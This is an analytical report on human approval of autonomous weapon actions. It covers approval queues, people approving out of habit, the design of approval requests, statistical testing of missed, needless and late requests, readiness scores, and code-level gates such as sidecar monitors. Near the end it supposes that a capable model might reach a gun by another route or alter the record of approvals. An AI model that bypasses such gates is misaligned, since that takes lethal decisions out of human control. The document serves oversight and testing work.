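Needless requests slow down the necessary ones because they are in the same queue. Suppose nine out of ten requests from the ten vehicles are needless. Without them, the officer would answer the 12 necessary requests an hour in about 16 seconds on average, and only 4 percent would take longer than 50 seconds. With them, the average is 30 seconds, and 19 percent take longer than 50. If he could take the necessary requests first, as soon as he finished the current one, their average would fall to about 23 seconds. But a system that could identify needless requests wouldn't send them. A system that can't identify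 them can at least put requests to fire ahead of requests to leave the port, and requests with little time left ahead of the rest.

Real delays will often be longer, because many vehicles request approval at once during a raid. If all ten send a request in the same second, the last one waits about 150 seconds for an answer, even though the officer has been idle for much of the hour.

An overloaded officer can clear the queue by thinking less about each request. If he serves 20 vehicles and cuts his time per request from 15 seconds to 7.5, he is busy half the time and the average request is answered in 15 seconds, including the wait. Even if he had stopped looking at the video, a headquarters that measured only response times would see a great improvement.

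### How often people approve without looking

There is much more data on approvals for software agents than for weapons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each action by default, though users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent.

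Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between instructions) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That's plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes the users missed. Only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Other users stopped it because it was slow or they already had what they needed.

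Monitoring a system also works better when people can undo mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions its models took through its public interface were irreversible, but a shot fired at a boat cannot be undone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of requests for single actions. This proves little by itself, because most of those actions were probably safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

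The testers were working on a practice system and had nothing of their own to lose, so an officer deciding whether to kill someone would surely check more carefully. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over to the officer, though part of it may have arisen because testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

Anthropic was also making the case for a product. The company has since replaced most of these requests with an automated checker, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the checker alone. People who approve by habit add almost nothing to a good automated check, though human approval may still be needed when the checker lacks information, as the Patriot's software did.

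### What a good request contains

A request that says only "Hostile vessel. Fire?" gives the officer the machine's conclusion and nothing to test it with. A better one has five parts. For the patrol boat, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Fire the machine gun at the grey launch |
| Rule that triggered the request | The port commander must approve any shot at a vessel |
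| Evidence for and against | For: it is heading for the pier at 30 knots and hasn't answered the radio. Against: the harbour pilots use a launch of this size, and nobody has tried their channel |
| Time left | 40 seconds |
| Fallback | Hold fire and keep warning the launch |

The rule shows the officer what he is deciding. If the boat had asked because two orders conflicted, he would need to choose between the orders instead of judging the launch. The fallback shows him what happens if he needs longer. If he weren't sure that the boat would hold fire, he might approve just to be safe instead of taking all 40 seconds.

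Evidence against the identification is the hardest part of the request to supply, because software that has misidentified the launch may not find any. The request should therefore also list the checks that couldn't be made. The Patriot crew knew that the aircraft hadn't replied. A display that added "codes for coalition aircraft not loaded" would have shown them that the missing reply was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed.

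Researchers have tested parts of such a request, but apparently not all five together in a weapon. The West Point experiment tested one kind of evidence, the adviser's record. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two, so an officer may need training to use this information.

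In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI showed them a confident prediction. The best policy in their setting was to let the AI decide the confident cases and send people the uncertain ones together with its prediction. For weapons, that policy would shorten the queue of requests, but it would also let the machine act on its confident mistakes, which an enemy would try to cause. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that designs work best when they make people verify the output for themselves. A patrol boat's system could do this by showing the officer the video and prompting him to say what he sees before it displays its proposal. The cadets also worked this way, which may partly explain why they did well. This step takes several seconds, so it suits requests to fire better than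 requests to film a trawler.

Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions. A plan gives the purpose and the steps together, which may make it easier to judge. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so these rates don't measure how well they spot danger.

Another idea is to make people slow down. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes at least five seconds for human review, with exceptions for systems that shoot down incoming munitions. That would prevent a reflexive click, but the cadets had more than five seconds just to look at the shape of an aircraft.

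### The case for command in advance

Some researchers conclude that approving single actions is the wrong place to put human judgment. Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass make their own version of this argument in *Meaningful Human Command*, a phrase they borrow from Devitt. They want machines to fit into mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the execution to subordinates. They argue that constant supervision loses the speed that autonomy offers and depends on radio links the enemy will attack. They also reject the worry that nobody would be responsible for what the machine does, because people made a chain of decisions that led to its use.

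In a fictional example of this, a ground vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he picks the partly covered one. He tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust later slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 percent, so it reports this and carries on. Then a fallen tree requires a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request giving the reason, the risk to its machinery and the soldier's condition, but the request doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when he hears.

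In the story, the commander considers his main decision properly because he makes it once, before the vehicle leaves, with the alternatives in front of him. He would probably have done worse with forty requests about ruts and branches. But the vehicle gains authority when it loses its link, which gives an enemy a reason to jam it. That extra authority is acceptable for a detour when waiting could kill the injured man aboard, but not for a decision to fire. The commander's late approval also couldn't have stopped anything. Since the story is invented, it doesn't show that a real vehicle would understand what the commander wanted.

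The Tornado inquiry supports the argument better than the story does. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the contributory factors the board found, including the criteria for classifying missiles, the ROE, the firing doctrine, the crew's training and the control of the airspace. People had settled most of these before the Tornado appeared on the radar, and better decisions then would have helped more than a more alert crew that night.

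But those were also decisions made in advance, and poor ones. A commander who sets a bad rule repeats the mistake every time the rule applies, unless somebody can notice and stop it. A later report is usually enough when a robot chooses its route. Separate approval is worth keeping before a shot at a crewed vessel, as long as requests are rare enough for the officer to study each one and the officer has some information that the machine doesn't. The Patriot crew had the authority to refuse, but very little information that could have shown them the software was wrong.

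## How is it tested whether a system asks when it should?

An officer can refuse a bad shot only if the system asks for approval. Before a force relies on it to do so, testers put the system in situations where they already know whether it should ask, and count its errors.

### Counting missed, needless and late requests

Testers need three rates for each trigger:

- The missed rate is the share of cases meeting the trigger in which the system went ahead without asking.
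- The late rate is the share of cases meeting the trigger in which the system asked but left too little time for an answer.
- The needless rate is the share of cases not meeting the trigger in which the system asked anyway.

The threshold for "too little time" should be based on officers' measured answering times. If 95 percent of their answers arrive within 60 seconds, a request that gives them only 20 seconds counts as late, even if one officer happened to answer in time.

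Even a system that asks needlessly in few cases can send mostly needless requests. Suppose 1,800 vessels pass an uncrewed patrol boat in a month, and it asks needlessly about 2 percent of them. If it also sends ten requests that the rules require, the watch officer gets about 46 requests, nearly four out of five of them needless.

Testers also need to know the correct answer for each scene. A simulator records where every person is, and in a real harbour the testers can put crews in the boats themselves. For a trigger that calls for judgement, several officers should separately mark whether the boat should have asked in each scene. If they disagree, the navy should rewrite the rule before it treats the boat's behaviour as an error.

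Once the boat is in service, missed requests are the hardest errors to count because the log has no entry for them, so someone has to review encounters in which the boat didn't ask. If five of the month's other 1,754 passages should have produced a request, someone who reviews 100 of those passages at random has only about a 25 percent chance of finding any of the five.

### What an average hides

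Suppose testers stage 1,000 cases in which the patrol boat should ask, with these invented results:

| Case | Times staged | Missed | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the port boundary | 700 | 0 | 7 |
| Approaching a vessel with people in plain view | 280 | 1 | 14 |
| Approaching a vessel whose crew are lying down or under cover | 20 | 8 | 2 |

Overall, the boat fails to ask in 0.9 percent of the cases in which it should, but it fails in 3 percent of approaches to crewed vessels and in 40 percent of those approaches where the crew are hard to see. A supplier could halve the overall rate by staging another 1,000 boundary crossings, without changing the boat.

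Testers should therefore at least report results separately for each trigger. Larwood and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy for each subclass, and comparing performance on the training and test data with performance on data from where the system will operate.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Let *p* be the true missed rate for one trigger. If trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to push that chance down to 5 percent:

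*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a system fails to ask for required approval less than 1 percent of the time, testers need 299 trials with no such failures. They need about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1 percent. If the system fails to ask once, the 1 percent claim requires 473 trials in total.

Only cases in which the boat should ask count towards these totals. If one fishing boat in a hundred meets the trigger, a fleet of sixty provides three such cases every five mornings. Collecting 300 would take 500 mornings, so testers have to stage most of the cases.

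A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. A boat that misses one case in 200 has half the miss rate that the 1 percent standard allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. A supplier whose boat fails will want to adjust the software and try again. If it submits 20 versions that each miss 1 percent of cases, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes by luck. The navy should therefore ask to see the failed attempts too.

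The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running ten scenes 30 times each gives 300 runs, but if the software responds the same way to every run of a scene, they count as only ten trials. Ten trials can support only a claim that the missed rate is below 26 percent.

It also assumes that the trials resemble operations, which is the weaker assumption. Suppose the testers ran all 300 trials in daylight, but a third of the real cases come at night, when the boat misses 20 percent of them. The boat would then miss about 7 percent of all real cases, even if it never missed one by day. Larwood and colleagues say that how to validate an operating domain, the range of conditions a system is supposed to handle, is an open research question. An enemy makes this harder because he will look for conditions that the testers left out.

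### Proofs, simulations, trials and exercises

A proof can cover every case, but only for the logic. The Naval Postgraduate School group, for example, assumes in its proofs about mission graphs that the vehicle reports events correctly.

Simulation can supply thousands of trials, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a child in a dinghy drifting into the line of fire, but simulated radar returns and camera images may be easier to interpret than real ones. Field trials use real sensors in real fog and swell, but a navy might manage only a few dozen a month. Exercises include the watch officer, the radio and his other duties. They are the best way to measure late requests, because the notice he needs depends on what else he is doing. However, they produce few cases, and the participants know that no lives are at risk.

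*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling different kinds of evidence without checking whether they depend on each other, share a cause of failure or apply to different conditions. Without these checks, 2,900 simulated trials and 100 at sea should not be added together and reported as 3,000. If engineers loaded the same wrong harbour chart into the simulator and the boat, the boat could pass both sets of trials and still cross the real boundary without asking.

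A better use of the 100 sea trials is to check the simulator. Testers can recreate each trial in simulation and see whether the boat makes the same errors. If it failed to ask for approval five times at sea but never in the recreated trials, the other simulated trials are poor evidence of how often it fails to ask when it should.

The paper recommends setting out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument for a limited claim. For the patrol boat, the claim might be that in this harbour, by day and in waves under a metre, version 4 of the software sends more than 99 percent of the approval requests it should send before approaching crewed vessels. The assurance case also lists the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

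### Readiness levels

Some American researchers want to turn such tests into a score called an autonomy readiness level. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tried this in *REBAR* on a simulated quadcopter that searched an area for targets, such as a mobile radar, and reported them. A tester describes a scene in ordinary language, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into a specification, and other software generates variants. The experiment used 215 variants, which differed in the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the number and distance of civilians.

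The scores are based on five principles for military AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues broke these down into 135 results that a computer can check, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. The difficulty of each result, from 0 to 100, depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude, and is set by the easiest of them. A drone that achieves a result scores that result's difficulty, so it gets little credit for finding a truck in heavy rain but no fog. A second number, the share of results achieved, is called confidence, but it differs from the statistical confidence in the formula above.

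The score can be misleading without the confidence percentage. When the program combines several results, it takes the lowest difficulty among those the drone achieved. In the paper's example, three results have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A run that achieves all three gets a score of 30 with 100 percent confidence. A run that fails only the easiest gets a score of 50 with 67 percent confidence, so a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

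The quadcopter classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission. But confidence that it would avoid marking targets near civilian bystanders was low, even in easy conditions, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be. This may be because the conditions they describe for engaging a target cover how certain the identification is, but not who is nearby. Averaging all 135 results equally would have nearly hidden the failure, since a zero on one result lowers the average by only 0.7 percentage points.

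Their simulator can also replace the drone's camera software with perfect detections, which would help to explain a missed request. If the drone asks when it gets perfect detections, the fault lies in recognition. Otherwise, it lies in the drone's rules or reasoning.

These results give no missed rate for approval requests, because none of the five attributes that Diller and colleagues report measures whether the system asks for approval. Testers could add a result such as "sends a request before coming within 100 metres", but they would also need more runs. Even 215 runs without a missed request would support only a claim that the missed rate is below 1.4 percent. The 215 runs were split across 12 levels of difficulty, with about 18 runs at each, and 18 runs without a missed request would support only a claim that the rate at that level is below 15 percent.

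*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a related scheme developed by Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin. It gives a weapon a number and an optional letter for each of the same five principles. The number concerns the law of war, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. An A, for instance, is for deliberately reducing harm to civilians instead of merely tolerating it.

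Testers base the level on three assessments. Before any simulation starts, they rate the difficulty of the mission and the weapon's capability, as shown by its design and earlier tests. They then generate many versions of the mission and rate what the weapon does in each. The worked example is the convoy scene that Arkin's group used for the ethical governor. The results are meant to be evidence in a graph of claims, with "the weapon acts ethically" at the top and directly testable claims at the bottom.

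Arkin and colleagues describe the graph as still under development. They report no test results and give no formula for combining the three assessments. It's also unclear what a percentage improvement on legality would measure. A weapon that asks for every required approval and one that misses a few could differ on this measure by only a point or not at all.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes running a digital copy of a weapon in two scenarios and ranking the scenarios by expected utility, to show where using the weapon would be more favourable. Because expected utility combines several attributes into one total, a good result on one can offset a bad result on another, so a commander would still need a separate figure for how often the system fails to ask when it should.

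### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Georgia Tech work is part of ASIMOV, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its paper cites the call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), and quotes the programme's aim. Two of its four authors work for Lockheed Martin, one of seven contractors that DARPA named in December 2024 (DARPA, 2024). *REBAR* doesn't mention ASIMOV but very probably belongs to it. DARPA funded the research, and several of its authors work for Kitware, another of the seven contractors. Others work for the company that makes the Falcon simulator. That company, now called Duality AI, announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

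ASIMOV, a DARPA programme that doesn't build weapons, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a system is to perform it. It treats following the commander's intent as a key part of this. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the start, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the programme's planned benchmarks to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale for the maturity of equipment. It describes two phases lasting 24 months in total, so the programme should finish around the end of 2026 if it has kept to schedule. DARPA's official page, *ASIMOV*, lists no results or end date, and the programme doesn't seem to have produced an agreed benchmark yet.

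### Writing down what a system must not do

Buyers of military equipment usually specify what it shall do, but Fasano and Silva (2026) argue in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that for software that learns, buyers must also specify what it shall not do. Both have long worked on American submarine programmes, and they wrote the study at the Naval Postgraduate School with uncrewed undersea vehicles in mind.

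They derive these "negative requirements" from safety analysis, legal review and the ROE, and trace each to a particular hazard. Some act as approval triggers, such as a ban on entering a region without authorization. A separate program, which they call a sidecar, monitors the mission software and blocks any action that breaks a requirement. They suggest giving the sidecar to a different contractor, so that the company paid for mission performance has no reason to loosen the limits.

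The two kinds of requirement need different tests. To test "the boat shall ask before it leaves the port", testers take the boat to the port boundary and check that it sends a request. To test "the boat shall not leave the port without a valid approval", they try to make it leave without one. Fasano and Silva propose scenario tests, stress tests and fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose. On the patrol boat, testers could freeze the position fix near the boundary, send an approval meant for another vessel, or hold back the commander's answer until it has expired.

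A force needs both kinds of requirement, because a boat that reaches the boundary, gets blocked and stays there without asking anyone satisfies every negative one. Fasano and Silva define a negative requirement as one that holds "under any conditions", but no number of trials without a violation can show that. Engineers may be able to prove it, but only for the sidecar's logic.

Fasano and Silva apply their framework to an imaginary vehicle, run no tests, and leave validation to future research. They also expect the sidecar to enforce ethical considerations as executable logic, which seems optimistic for rules that depend on words like "reasonable".

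### Rules as text and rules as code

Software agents sometimes break written rules, even when the rules are complete. In the AM-Bench tests by Huang and colleagues, agents with complete instructions broke a constraint in about 1.3 percent of attempts.

When a system's rules are text in a language model's instructions, they make the model more likely to ask for approval but don't physically prevent it from acting without approval. Testers can only count how often the model obeys, and the result applies only to that combination of model, wording and surrounding software. They would need about 3,000 trials of each trigger, with no missed requests, to support a miss rate below 0.1 percent. Even then, a longer mission or a strangely worded order might produce behaviour that never appeared in the trials.

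Separate code between the model and the gun can withhold the firing signal unless it has a valid approval. This code is much easier to test than the model. The patrol boat's firing rule depends on three facts. Two can be true, false or unknown, and the third can only be true or false, so engineers can check all 18 combinations in less than a second.

Those 18 checks don't cover false information from a sensor, and they don't help if the model can reach the gun by another route or alter the record of approvals. Testers should assume that a capable model may find such a route, and should search for one themselves. As under AULA, the model can still suggest extra requests for approval, as long as it can't cancel a required one.

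### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one set of rules, one version of the software and one theatre. Changing any of these can alter the error rates, but not every change requires every test:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or reworded rule | The coded rules, conflicts with older rules, and missed and needless requests for the new trigger |
| New recognition software | Missed and needless requests for every trigger that depends on it |
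| New theatre | The same recognition tests, with local vessels, weather and light |
| New radio, display or staffing | Late requests, in an exercise |

A move to a new theatre is the easiest change to overlook because the boat itself stays the same. A boat that recognizes the crews of steel trawlers may miss people in low wooden canoes.

Fasano and Silva want engineers to recheck every negative requirement after each update to the mission software, because a retrained model can improve on average but get worse at something it used to do well. With seven triggers and 299 trials for each, one full round takes 2,093 trials. Monthly updates would require about 25,000 trials a year, which only simulation can provide. The count also restarts whenever engineers correct a miss, because the earlier clean trials tested different software.

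Blycha and colleagues propose a way to detect changes to a system's model. Under AULA, the force would register the exact state of each system's model and tie the weapons review to that state. The next verification would detect any later change, and the system could lose some or all of its permissions. An altered model could run until that verification, so the checks would have to be frequent.

Registration also can't detect a change in the surroundings. A new fishing season may triple the number of small boats in the harbour without any change to the software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stating in advance which changes or observations require new tests or tighter limits. The navy could decide, for example, that if needless requests double within a week, the patrol boat must stay 300 metres from other vessels instead of 100 until someone finds out why.
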